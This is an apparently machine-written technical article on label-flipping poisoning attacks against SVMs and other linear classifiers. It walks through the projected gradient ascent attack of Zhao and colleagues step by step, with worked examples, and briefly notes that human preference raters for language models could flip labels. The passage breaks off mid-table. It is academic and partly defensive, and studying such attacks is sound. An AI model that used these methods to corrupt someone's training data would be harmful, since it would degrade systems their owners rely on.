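# Label-contamination attacks on empirical risk minimisation by projected gradient ascent

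## Training from labels an attacker can change

A label contamination attack corrupts a machine-learning model through the labels on its training data. The attacker leaves the examples (e-mails, images, customer records) unchanged but alters some of the answers attached to them, so that a model trained on them makes the errors the attacker wants. The attack is a form of data poisoning, which covers any tampering with training data. Most of the theory concerns classifiers that sort inputs into two classes by a weighted sum, because researchers can calculate how a changed label affects the trained model for these classifiers.

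Spam filtering is the best-documented case. Webmail providers let users mark messages as spam or not spam and use these votes to improve the filter. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of such votes at a large provider. They found that spammers used thousands of hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let the spammers' own servers keep sending for longer. Their detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17 per cent. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview that draws on work defending Google's services against abuse, counted at least four large attempts to skew the Gmail filter with false "not spam" reports between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He did not report how far any of them moved the filter.

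### Who can change labels

In the webmail case the attacker needs only an account. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2014) describes PDFRate, an online tool for detecting malicious PDF files, which prompted users to confirm or correct its verdicts on the files they submitted and could then learn from their replies. The paper also describes classifiers that some researchers train to recognise "crowdturfing" sites, where customers pay workers to run spam campaigns on social networks. The training data come from those sites, so the sites' administrators can pollute the data at will.

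An attacker can also change labels that come from paid workers or from a service's users. *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (Zhao, An and colleagues, 2017), whose attack is the main subject here, gives the examples of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and Netflix users, whose ratings feed the company's recommendations. People who rate a language model's outputs are in a similar position, because marking which of two answers is better supplies a two-valued label. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) warn more generally that training data are in danger wherever developers rely on human effort to produce them.

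These channels give an attacker less control over the labels than researchers usually assume. Someone with a mail account can relabel only the mail they receive, whereas Zhao and colleagues let the attacker change any labels in the training set, up to a fixed number. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the system and its training data perfectly and that every label is equally hard to flip. They made these assumptions to find the greatest damage that a given number of flips could do.

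### Empirical risk minimisation

Suppose that an input x is a list of numbers, for instance how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs in an e-mail, and that its label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = wᵀx = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here w is the weight vector and f is the decision function. The classifier predicts spam if f(x) is positive and legitimate mail if it is negative. Most classifiers also add a constant b, the bias, to the sum. Putting a 1 at the front of every x and b at the front of w includes the bias in the same formula.

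Training means choosing w. Ideally one would choose the weights with the smallest expected loss over all the mail that will ever arrive, a quantity that statisticians call the risk. Nobody knows the distribution of future mail, so the learner minimises the loss on the n examples at hand instead, and this is the empirical risk. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), in the form that Zhao and colleagues use, looks for the w that makes the following sum as small as possible:

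C · Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + ½‖w‖²

The loss L measures how badly the output f(xᵢ) fits the label yᵢ. The second term, half the sum of the squared weights, penalises large weights, which tend to fit chance patterns in the sample. The constant C sets the weight of the losses relative to this penalty. When C is small, the penalty dominates, so the classifier follows the labels less closely and any single label has less influence. Some authors divide the sum of losses by n, which only rescales C for a fixed training set.

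An attacker can exploit the use of empirical risk in place of true risk. The learner's only information about the true labels comes from the recorded ones, and when some of these are false, the training procedure still minimises the loss on them, as it was designed to do.

Three choices of L give the three linear classifiers that Zhao and colleagues attacked. All three losses depend on the label and the output only through their product m = y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the classifier's confidence. The table shows one point with f(x) = 2 and true label +1, before and after an attacker flips the label, with the weights held fixed.

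| Loss | Classifier | Formula | True label (m = 2) | Flipped label (m = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | Support vector machine (SVM) | max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | 3 |
| Logistic | Logistic regression | log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Squared | Least-squares SVM (LS-SVM) | (1 − m)² | 1 | 9 |

Only the squared loss, (1 − m)², penalises this point for being correct by too large a margin, giving it a loss of 1. Zhao and colleagues call it the squared hinge loss, a name normally used for the square of max(0, 1 − m). Because y² = 1, (1 − m)² equals (y − f(x))², the ordinary squared error of regression. An LS-SVM is therefore ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the weights) on labels of +1 and −1.

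### Margin, support vectors and dual variables

At the minimum of the training objective its derivative with respect to w is zero. The penalty contributes w to that derivative, and each training point contributes C·L′(mᵢ)·yᵢxᵢ, where L′ is the slope of the loss as m changes. Moving the points to the other side of the equation gives

w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with αᵢ = −C·L′(mᵢ)

The trained weight vector is thus a weighted sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The dual variable αᵢ measures how much point i contributes to the model. Zhao and colleagues take the formula for the weight vector from the Representer Theorem, which Kimeldorf and Wahba proved around 1970, and use it to derive the gradient for their attack.

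The dual variables αᵢ of an SVM divide the training data into three groups. The hinge loss is flat where m is greater than 1 and falls with slope −1 where m is less than 1. The lines f(x) = 1 and f(x) = −1 bound a strip around the decision boundary, called the margin, which gets wider as the weights get smaller. A point outside the strip and on the correct side of the boundary has zero loss and αᵢ = 0. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues call it a reserve vector. A point inside the strip or on the wrong side of the boundary, which they call an error vector, has αᵢ = C, the largest possible value. Points exactly on the edge of the strip, the margin vectors, can have any value from 0 to C. All points with αᵢ above zero are support vectors, and they alone determine w, so deleting every reserve vector and retraining would give the same classifier.

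Logistic regression has no such division. Its loss is never flat, and αᵢ = C/(1 + eᵐ) lies strictly between 0 and C, so even a point that the model classifies with great confidence contributes slightly to w. For the squared loss, αᵢ is proportional to 1 − mᵢ, so it is negative for points beyond the margin.

The formula also allows curved boundaries. Substituting it into f(x) = wᵀx gives an expression in which the inputs appear only in the products xᵢᵀx. If each product is replaced with a kernel, another measure of similarity, the same method fits a linear classifier in a larger space, and its boundary may be curved in the original space. The usual example is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, under which similarity decreases with distance.

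An example with four points on a line shows the effect of flipping labels. Let the inputs be −3, −1, 1 and 3, let each label be the sign of its input, and train an SVM with C = 1 and no bias, so that w is a single number. The minimum is at w = 1. The inner points lie on the edge of the margin, with dual variables that add up to 1, and the outer points are reserve vectors. If an attacker flips the labels of the two inner points, w falls to 1/3 and all four predictions still match the original labels. If the attacker flips the labels of the two outer points instead, w becomes −1/3 and all four predictions are wrong by the original labels.

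The harmful flips fell on points that contributed nothing to the original w. If the dual variables were held fixed, flipping these points would have no effect, because their terms in the formula are zero. Retraining gives them weight. In the example, each flipped point ends up with a dual variable of 7/18, which is enough to outweigh the inner points because the flipped points lie three times as far out. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues exploited this in one of their attacks, which preferentially flips reserve vectors, which they considered most likely to become margin or error vectors once mislabelled.

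### Chosen flips and random mistakes

Wrong labels are common even without an attacker, and learning algorithms often work well despite them. For the squared loss, this is because the trained weights depend linearly on the labels. If every label has the same chance p of being wrong, the expected weight vector is the original multiplied by 1 − 2p. When p is below one half, the vector gets shorter but keeps its direction, and the predicted class depends only on direction. An attacker can change the direction by choosing flips that shift the weights in a common direction.

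Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared random and adversarial label flips on artificial data. They trained a linear SVM on 100 linearly separable points, flipped 20 of the labels by different rules and measured the error on 800 further points. The error was 1.8 per cent with clean labels and 1.9 per cent with random flips. Flipping the points nearest the boundary, as a careless labeller might, raised it to 6.9 per cent, and flipping the furthest raised it to 9.5 per cent. ALFA (Adversarial Label Flip Attack), their algorithm for choosing the flips jointly, raised it to 21.8 per cent. On a second data set with a curved boundary, random flips raised the error of an SVM with an RBF kernel from 5.1 to 9.4 per cent, while ALFA raised it to 40.8 per cent. They concluded that it may be too optimistic to rely on learning methods whose robustness assumes random noise. A noise-tolerant SVM also performed badly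 under ALFA.

### What kind of attack this is

A poisoning attack changes the classifier itself, so the damage reaches inputs that the attacker never touches. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the model is already trained and the attacker alters only the input, for example by disguising a malicious program's code until the detector fails to flag it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), distinguishes a mixed type, the backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants a weakness during training and later activates it with a trigger in the input.

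A label contamination attack puts false labels on genuine inputs, whereas some other poisoning attacks use malicious inputs that are correctly labelled. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed that an attacker with access to 1 per cent of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless. Their attacker wrote messages full of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter's owner correctly labelled them as spam, and the filter learned to associate ordinary words with spam.

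Attacks also differ in purpose. An availability attack tries to lower the model's overall accuracy until its owner can no longer rely on it. An integrity attack seeks particular predictions on chosen inputs and may leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact, which makes the attack harder to notice. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the first with an attacker who degrades a recommender system and the second with a spammer who wants certain spam to pass as regular mail. Goldblum and colleagues make much the same distinction, using the terms "untargeted" and "targeted". Nelson and colleagues showed that SpamBayes was vulnerable to both kinds. In addition to the general attack, they built a focused one that kept specific messages from reaching their victims. The false votes at Gmail look like integrity attacks, since a spammer gains nothing from a filter so poor that people stop using the service.

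### How the attack developed

The first label attacks on SVMs were availability attacks, which aim only to increase the model's errors. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, made a preliminary study of how SVMs hold up when an adversary picks the wrong labels, and chose the flips by rules of thumb. A year later, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert formulated the choice of flips as an optimisation problem with a budget and derived ALFA from it. In the same year, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks Against Support Vector Machines*, used gradient ascent to place malicious new points in the training set. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues adapted that technique to labels in 2014 by letting each label vary continuously, climbing the gradient of the SVM's error and rounding the result to actual flips. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching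 to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, let the attacker aim for a specific model instead of only more errors. Their bilevel formulation, an optimisation problem with training nested inside it, covered logistic and linear regression as well as SVMs. In 2017, Zhao and colleagues combined these approaches by applying the bilevel formulation to label flips under a budget and searching for the flips by projected gradient ascent. Their method covered a family of ERM classifiers and both integrity and availability attacks. They also dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the victim model, and computed attacks on a substitute instead. By their own account, they were the first to study whether poisoning attacks transfer from one model to another. They cite the work of 2011 and 2012 as the earlier research on label contamination but do not cite the 2014 study, although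 its relaxed labels and gradient steps make it the closest relative of their own method.

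## What the attacker maximises and how many labels may change

Zhao and colleagues state the attack as an optimisation problem that contains the learner's own optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the flip vector z that solves this bilevel program:

maximise over z: wᵀw* / (‖w‖ ‖w*‖)

subject to

w minimises C · Σᵢ L(y′ᵢ, wᵀxᵢ) + ½‖w‖²

y′ᵢ = yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ) for every training point i

Σᵢ zᵢ ≤ B

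zᵢ = 0 or 1 for every i

The flip vector z has one entry zᵢ per training point. The factor 1 − 2zᵢ equals 1 when zᵢ is 0, which leaves the label unchanged, and −1 when zᵢ is 1, which changes the label's sign. The sum of the entries is the number of flips, which may not exceed the budget B. The line defining w describes ordinary training on the contaminated labels y′. The attacker maximises the cosine of the angle between the trained weights w and the target weights w*, which the attacker has fixed beforehand.

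The attacker cannot set w directly. But the penalty ½‖w‖² makes the training objective strictly convex, so it has a single minimum and each set of labels leads to exactly one weight vector. The attacker can therefore treat the cosine as a function of z alone.

### Risk, distance or angle

The most direct thing to maximise is the risk on the true labels. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues start from it, but their attacker knows the distribution of future inputs no better than the learner does. They therefore put the training objective in its place and evaluate it on the original labels:

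½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The function f comes from training on the flipped labels y′, while the loss uses the true labels y. The hinge loss replaces the number of errors, so a point far on the wrong side of the boundary adds more to the loss than one that is narrowly wrong.

Mei and Zhu instead minimise half the squared distance to the target weights, ½‖w − w*‖². This suits an attacker who cares about the weights themselves. Their technical report of the same year, *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015), describes a model that separates benign from malignant breast tumours. The attacker wants to reverse the weight of one feature and leave the others alone, so that an expert who reads the model draws the opposite conclusion about that feature. Mei and Zhu call this an attractive attack. In a repulsive attack, the attacker only wants to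 push the model away from what it would have been.

A linear classifier's predictions depend on the direction of w but not its length, and the same is true of the cosine. The four-point example from the introduction, with inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 and C = 1, shows how the three objectives differ. The attacker may flip up to two labels, and the target is w* = −1.

| Labels flipped | Trained w | Hinge loss on true labels | Distance to w* | Cosine with w* | Wrong predictions |
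|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Any one | 1/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | −1 | 0 |
| Both inner | 1/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | −1 | 0 |
| One inner, one outer | 0 | 4 | 1 | undefined | no prediction |
| Both outer | −1/3 | 20/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 4 |

All three objectives favour flipping both outer labels. Every prediction is then wrong and the cosine is at its maximum, but the distance is still 2/3, so an attacker who minimises it would keep flipping labels to lengthen w without changing any prediction. A single flip weakens the model, which changes both the loss and the distance, but the cosine stays the same until w changes sign. This is an extreme case because a single weight can point in only two directions. With two or more weights, the cosine can take any value between −1 and 1.

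An attacker must also choose how many predictions the objective should cover. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, computed the worst possible label flips for very wide neural networks, which behave like kernel SVMs, on a graph of linked papers. When the attacker could flip a fifth of the training labels, they could not guarantee any single prediction against flips chosen for that prediction alone. But when the attacker had to use one set of flips for the whole test set, more than 40 per cent of the predictions stayed the same whichever set was chosen.

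### Building the target weights

The attacker starts with an objective model f*, which can be any rule that labels each input +1 or −1. To represent f* as a weight vector, the attacker trains a linear classifier on data labelled by f*. The resulting vector w* is the closest linear approximation to f* on those data, so if f* has a curved boundary, even a victim model that matches w* exactly will disagree with f* on some inputs.

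For an integrity attack, the data are the test inputs that the attacker cares about, with the labels f*(xᵢ). A spammer would take the spam they want delivered and label it legitimate. Zhao and colleagues also allow inputs the attacker is neutral about, which matter a good deal in practice. A classifier trained only on spam labelled as legitimate would let nearly everything through, and a filter that resembled it would soon attract attention. Adding ordinary mail and ordinary spam with their usual labels keeps the target close to a working filter.

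Mei and Zhu made a target in much the same way from 1,600 wines. They relabelled each wine as good if its alcohol content was above average, trained an SVM on the new labels, and took its weights, with a large one on alcohol, as w*. (Their attacker then pursued this target by altering the wines' recorded features, not their labels.)

For a kernel SVM, the attacker builds w* in the kernel's feature space. With an RBF kernel that space has infinitely many dimensions, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with random Fourier features. They project each input onto q random directions and take the sine and cosine of each projection, which gives a vector of 2q numbers. The inner product of two such vectors is close to the kernel's value for the two inputs. The vector w* then has 2q + 1 entries, including one for the bias.

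For an availability attack, Zhao and colleagues learn w* from the whole training set with every label reversed. In the linear case the attacker can write down the answer without this extra training. Each of the three losses depends on the label and the output only through their product, so L(yᵢ, wᵀxᵢ) = ℓ(yᵢwᵀxᵢ) for some function ℓ. Let J(w; y) be the training objective for weights w and labels y. Reversing all the labels gives

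J(w; −y) = C · Σᵢ ℓ(−yᵢwᵀxᵢ) + ½‖w‖² = C · Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ(−w)ᵀxᵢ) + ½‖−w‖² = J(−w; y)

A weight vector w therefore has the same objective value on the reversed labels as −w has on the true labels. If ŵ is the minimiser for the true labels, then −ŵ is the minimiser for the reversed labels. So w* = −ŵ, provided that the attacker uses the same loss and value of C as the learner.

In an availability attack, the attacker's objective is −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the clean weights ŵ and the contaminated weights w. It is −1 with no flips, 0 when the two vectors are at right angles, and would be 1 if the attacker could flip every label. Projected gradient ascent (PGA), the search method of Zhao and colleagues, therefore maximises the tilt of the separating hyperplane rather than the number of errors.

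### When tilt and error part

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues had already used tilt against SVMs. One of their attacks, alfa-tilt, generates many sets of flips partly at random, trains an SVM on each and keeps the set that turns the hyperplane furthest. The printed formula maximises the cosine between the old and new weights, which would pick the smallest turn, but the text makes clear that they intended the largest. Zhao and colleagues' availability attack has the same objective and differs only in its search. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues described tilt as a surrogate for test error, assuming that the data are uniformly distributed in feature space.

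The surrogate is exact if the inputs are equally likely to lie in every direction from the origin. Two linear classifiers without a bias disagree on the two wedges between their boundaries. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, these wedges have probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between the classifiers' weight vectors. *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) uses this fact in a proof. Turning a classifier by 30 degrees therefore changes one prediction in six. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) relies on a weaker relation that holds for a wider family of distributions, including the Gaussian. After rescaling so that the data have mean zero and the same variance in every direction, the probability of disagreement is at least a fixed constant times the angle.

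Real features need not be uniformly distributed on a sphere. For example, an SVM with C = 1 and no bias learns w = (1, 0) from the four points (±1, ±0.01), each labelled by the sign of its first coordinate. Changing the weights to (0.1, 0.995) rotates them by 84 degrees but changes none of the four predictions. The output at (1, −0.01) is 0.1 − 0.00995, which is still positive, and the outputs at the other three points also keep their signs. On the uniform sphere, the same rotation would have changed 47 per cent of the predictions.

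A small tilt can also cause many errors. If the same four points are labelled by the sign of the second coordinate, the clean weights point along (0, 1). Turning them by one degree now puts two of the four points on the wrong side, so the classifier does no better than chance. An attacker who ranks sets of flips by tilt would prefer any set that turned the weights further, however little damage it did.

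Rescaling each feature to the same spread would fix this example, because the points would become the corners of a square. Rescaling does not help with correlated features, which stretch the data along a diagonal. The bias also disturbs the relation, because every extended input begins with a 1, so all of them lie on one side of the origin and cannot be symmetric about it. Tilt is a reasonable guide on data with roughly equal spread in all directions. On other data, an attack may use part of its budget to turn the hyperplane through regions that contain no data.

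### What a budget measures

Zhao and colleagues cap the number of flips and treat all labels as equally easy to change, as do Xiao, Biggio and colleagues. A count suits an attacker with a fixed supply of accounts or votes. Sabanayagam and colleagues instead cap the fraction of labels flipped, rounding down to a whole number of labels. With 20 labelled points, a 5 per cent cap allows one flip. Either cap can be converted into the other for a given data set, but as the data set grows, a fixed count becomes a smaller share of the labels. A fixed fraction implies that the number of labels the attacker can change grows in proportion to the data set, as it would for someone who controls one in twenty of the workers on a labelling platform.

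Neither cap restricts which labels the attacker can reach. In their technical report, Mei and Zhu give each label its own cost cᵢ, which they interpret as the effort of changing the label or the risk of detection, and require Σᵢ cᵢzᵢ ≤ L for a total budget L. Setting a label's cost above L puts it out of reach, so this rule can describe a webmail user who can relabel only the mail in one inbox. In their experiment on 699 tumour records, Mei and Zhu drew the costs at random between 1 and 10 rather than measuring them, and set L at 700, which they considered generous.

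The general formulation also lets the attacker weigh effort against success by minimising a sum of terms for each, with no hard cap required on the number of label changes. This suits an attacker whose risk of discovery rises with each change, but it requires specifying how much effort a given amount of damage is worth, which a simple budget avoids.

If the responses are real numbers, as in linear regression, limiting the number of changed responses is not enough, because the attacker could change one response by any amount. Mei and Zhu therefore measure the size of the vector δ of changes. If size is the sum of squares, the most efficient attack makes small changes to many responses, which requires access to nearly all of them. If it is the sum of absolute values, the most efficient attack makes one large change, which requires access to only one record but also a learner who does not check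 for outliers. For labels of +1 and −1, both measures are equivalent to counting flips. Each flip changes a label by exactly 2, so the sum of absolute values is twice the number of flips and the sum of squares is four times that number.

### What the attacker has to know

To evaluate a flip vector, the attacker must compute the weights that training would produce. This requires knowing every input and label in the training set, including the labels it leaves unchanged, as well as the loss, the constant C and any kernel with its settings. Mei and Zhu call full knowledge of the learning algorithm "a strong assumption" and adopt it as a starting point. In their wine experiment, the learner sets C by cross-validation, which tests several values on held-out parts of the data, and the attacker knows the chosen value.

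The program also assumes that the learner trains on the labels it receives without inspecting or cleaning them. Neither condition held for the spammers who voted from hijacked webmail accounts, because they could not see the provider's training data and the provider was looking for them. Zhao and colleagues partly relax the assumptions by computing the attack on a substitute model, but their attacker still uses the actual training set.

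The full-knowledge assumption holds for a defender who owns the classifier, because they have the data and the training procedure. They can solve the attacker's optimisation problem to find out how much harm a given number of label flips could do. Most work on exact solutions has this purpose.

### Why the best flips are hard to find

There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 100. Each choice needs a separate training run, so at a million runs a second an attacker would need about 17 million years to try them all. Sabanayagam and colleagues consider full enumeration infeasible beyond one or two flips, even on their small data sets.

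The attacker also cannot judge the labels one at a time. In the four-point example, any single flip gives w = 1/3, so comparing single flips does not reveal that the outer points are the ones to attack. An attacker who flips an inner point first cannot reverse the classifier with the one remaining flip.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues describe the SVM version as an NP-hard subset selection problem, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the number of points. They give no proof. Mei and Zhu point out that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, and according to *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024), this is so even when both levels are linear. This does not show that the SVM version is hard, because a hard general class can contain easy problems. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers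 to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that a more closely related problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether fewer than a given number of label changes would allow some linear classifier to fit all the training labels and give one test point the attacker's label. This result supports the claim of Xiao, Biggio and colleagues but does not prove it, because it leaves open whether SVM training would select such a classifier.

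Exact solutions exist for small problems. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace the training step with the equations and inequalities that any trained SVM satisfies, and rewrite these in linear form with three binary variables per training label. One records the label, and the other two record whether the dual variable is at 0 or at C. A standard solver then finds the worst flips for one prediction or for a whole test set, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit of this method at a few hundred labelled points.

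They also found a case in which the difficulty disappears. Let Qᵢⱼ be the similarity of training points i and j, which for a linear SVM is xᵢᵀxⱼ. If Σⱼ|Qᵢⱼ| is at most 1/C for every i, the penalty keeps the weights so small that no output on the training set exceeds 1 in absolute value. No point can then lie beyond the margin, and all the dual variables equal C whatever the labels are. The weights become C · Σᵢ y′ᵢxᵢ, so the effect of each flip does not depend on the others. With two classes, the best way to change one prediction is then to flip the labels that contribute most to it until its sign changes. In the four-point example, any C up to 1/24 is small enough, and this rule immediately picks the two outer points. A penalty this strong can reduce accuracy on clean data, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that their classifiers remained competitive. With more than two classes,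 forcing one particular wrong class is NP-hard again.

Outside this case attackers use approximations. The algorithm in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) flips one label at a time, each time choosing the one whose reversal causes the most errors on a validation set. For 20 flips among 100 points that takes 1,810 training runs. The attack in Mei and Zhu's technical report avoids training altogether. It flips the labels that the target model fits badly. If all flips count equally toward the attacker's limit, this only requires sorting the points by how much each flip would reduce the target model's loss. Mei and Zhu concede that the learner may not reach the target. In an availability attack, where w* = −ŵ, their rule means flipping the points that the clean model classifies correctly with the greatest confidence. On separable data these are the points furthest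 from the boundary, and in the comparison by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert flipping those caused less than half as many errors as ALFA. Zhao and colleagues keep training inside the optimisation problem and let the entries of z take fractional values during the search so that they can follow a gradient.

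## The projected gradient ascent algorithm step by step

Zhao and colleagues relax the problem so that each entry zᵢ of the flip vector lies between 0 and 1 and serves as a score for flipping label i. The method of Mei and Zhu that helped inspire PGA alters features, which can change by any small amount, but a label must end up as +1 or −1. PGA therefore keeps both the relaxed vector z, which it updates using the gradient, and the hard labels y′, on which the attacker trains a classifier.

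### The loop

The attacker supplies the training data, the target weights w*, the budget B, a step size η and a limit tₘₐₓ on the number of iterations.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | Number of training points n | z₀, a vector of n random numbers between 0 and 1 |
| 2. Round | z₀, original labels, B | Hard labels y′₀ |
| 3. Train | Training inputs, y′₀ | Dual variables α₀ and weights w₀ |
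| 4. Gradient step | zₜ₋₁, αₜ₋₁, wₜ₋₁, w*, η | zₜ₋₁ plus η times the gradient |
| 5. Project | The vector from step 4, B | zₜ, with entries from 0 to 1 and a sum of at most B |
| 6. Round | zₜ, original labels, B | Hard labels y′ₜ |
| 7. Retrain | Training inputs, y′ₜ | αₜ and wₜ |
| 8. Stop or repeat | z so far, the iteration count, tₘₐₓ | The latest hard labels, or a return to step 4 |

The count starts at 1 and the loop runs only while the count is below tₘₐₓ, so one run trains at most tₘₐₓ classifiers, including the first.

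In steps 3 and 7, the attacker solves for the dual variables and then sums the terms αᵢy′ᵢxᵢ to get the weights. For an SVM, this means solving a quadratic optimisation problem with every αᵢ between 0 and C, and for an LS-SVM, a system of linear equations. For logistic regression, Zhao and colleagues write the problem as maximising a convex function of α. The trained model lies at the minimum of that function, so "max" must be a typo for "min".

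The gradient in step 4 has one entry per training point, estimating how fast the cosine with w* would rise if that point's score increased. The attacker evaluates the gradient at the hard labels, using the α and w obtained by training on them, but adds the result to the relaxed z. These can be far apart. With 100 training points and a budget of 20, for instance, z might contain fifty entries of about 0.4, while the hard labels correspond to twenty entries of 1 and eighty of 0. As long as rounding gives the same hard labels, the gradient stays the same, and the attacker repeats the same step until the scores change order.

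Xiao, Biggio and colleagues avoided this mismatch in alfa-cr, their gradient attack on SVMs, by training on the fractional labels themselves. They compute the gradient at the point they step from, but no victim would train on a fractional label such as 0.4. In PGA, each wₜ is exactly what the victim would learn from y′ₜ if the attacker knows the victim's training procedure.

### Projection onto the allowed set

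After a gradient step, some entries of z may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, and the sum of all entries may exceed B. To correct this, Zhao and colleagues first clip negative entries to 0 and entries above 1 to 1. They then project the result onto an ℓ1 ball, the set of vectors whose entries have absolute values that sum to at most a given radius. They describe a ball "with diameter B", which taken strictly would limit the sum to B/2, but they also say the projection ensures a sum of at most B, so B must be the radius.

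If the clipped vector sums to at most B, the second stage does not change it. Otherwise, the attacker subtracts the same amount θ from every entry and replaces any negative results with 0, choosing θ so that the resulting entries sum to B.

With z = (1.6, 0.9, 0.4) and B = 1, clipping gives (1, 0.9, 0.4), which sums to 2.3. Subtracting θ = 0.45 from each entry and setting negative entries to 0 gives (0.55, 0.45, 0). The usual projection is the allowed point closest to z, which is (0.85, 0.15, 0), found by subtracting 0.75 from each entry of z and again setting negative entries to 0. It lies 1.13 from z, compared with 1.21 for the two-stage result. Both points are within the budget, but clipping first discards the 0.6 by which the first entry exceeded 1, so the first two entries end up nearly equal.

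The first two entries can even end up equal. If the second entry is 1.2 instead of 0.9, clipping reduces both to 1 and the two-stage rule gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). The attacker can flip only one label and cannot tell from this result which point had the higher score. The exact projection gives (0.7, 0.3, 0), which preserves the order.

The exact projection takes little more computation. The attacker subtracts a constant θ from the unclipped entries, clips the results to [0, 1], and searches for the θ that brings their sum down to B. Small steps also limit the error, because an entry that starts at or below 1 can exceed 1 by at most the size of its step.

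The first projection usually changes z far more than the later ones. The random entries of z₀ average one half, so their sum is about n/2, well above most budgets. With 1,000 points, a budget of 100 and a small first step, θ is about 0.55, and the projection sets about 550 entries to zero before the gradient has much influence. An entry at zero recovers only if a later gradient step raises it by more than the next θ. For an SVM, Zhao and colleagues' formula gives a gradient of zero wherever the dual variable is zero, so a reserve vector's entry cannot recover until retraining turns the point into a support vector.

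### Turning scores into labels

To obtain hard labels, the attacker sorts the entries of z from largest to smallest and flips the corresponding labels in that order until a stopping condition applies. Zhao and colleagues print the condition for continuing as

Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ z_Γ(j) ≤ B

where Γ(j) is the index of the j-th largest entry. The sum runs over i, but the term inside it depends only on j, so the left side is simply n times the j-th largest entry. Under this reading, the rule flips no labels at all if the largest entry exceeds B/n, and otherwise flips every label.

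The formula was presumably meant to be a running sum of the j largest entries, but that version also fails. After the projection, all the entries together add up to at most B, so every running sum does too, and the loop does not stop until it has flipped all n labels. On the starting vector z₀, which has not yet been projected, a running sum would flip slightly more labels than the budget allows, typically 22 with 100 points and a budget of 20, because even the largest random entries are a little below 1.

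A programmer who implemented the running-sum version might not notice the mistake, because in an availability attack on a linear classifier, reversing every label produces the target weights exactly and a cosine of 1, whatever the budget. Zhao and colleagues show attacks with 20 flips on 100 points and accuracy that depends on the budget, so they cannot have used this version in their experiments. They evidently flipped the labels with the B largest entries.

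The history of the rule supports this reading. The original ALFA algorithm of Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) ends with almost the same loop, but with a correct running sum. An earlier step also keeps the total score within the budget, so the loop taken literally would flip every label. Yet they state that a budget of C, with a cost of 1 per label, allows at most C flips, rounded down to a whole number. When Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later restated ALFA, they replaced the running sum with a count from 1 to the maximum number of flips. Zhao and colleagues used the original ALFA as a baseline and probably took the loop from it.

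The first author's doctoral thesis, *Advanced Attack and Defense Techniques in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhao, 2019), does not correct the condition and reprints both the main loop and the rounding rule unchanged. The original program would settle the question, but the conference paper links to no code and there seems to be no public release of PGA. By contrast, *lid svm*, a code repository that demonstrates a modified SVM under an ALFA attack, links to an implementation of ALFA on Biggio's website.

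If the scores add up to less than B, fewer than B of them may be positive. Flipping the B largest entries would then also flip labels with a score of zero, chosen by how the sorting routine orders ties. An attacker could leave those labels unchanged, since the budget is only an upper limit. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss this case.

### Stalls, cycles and restarts

Projected gradient ascent is guaranteed to approach a point where no small permitted move improves the objective to first order, provided that the objective is smooth, the gradient and projection are exact, and the steps are small enough. These guarantees do not cover PGA because its gradient is approximate and evaluated at the rounded labels, its projection is inexact, and the cosine the attacker actually obtains jumps whenever rounding produces a different set of flips. Zhao and colleagues do not prove convergence, define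 their convergence test, or report the step size and iteration limit they used.

A data set of three points shows how a run can fail. The points P = (1, 2) and Q = (1, −2) have the label +1, R = (−1.5, 0) has the label −1, and the learner is an SVM with C = 0.1 and no bias. With C this small, every dual variable equals C whatever the labels are, so the gradient has no approximation error. The clean weights are (0.35, 0), so the target of an availability attack points along (−1, 0).

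| Labels flipped | Trained w | Cosine with w* | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.35, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| P | (0.15, −0.40) | −0.35 | 1 |
| Q | (0.15, 0.40) | −0.35 | 1 |
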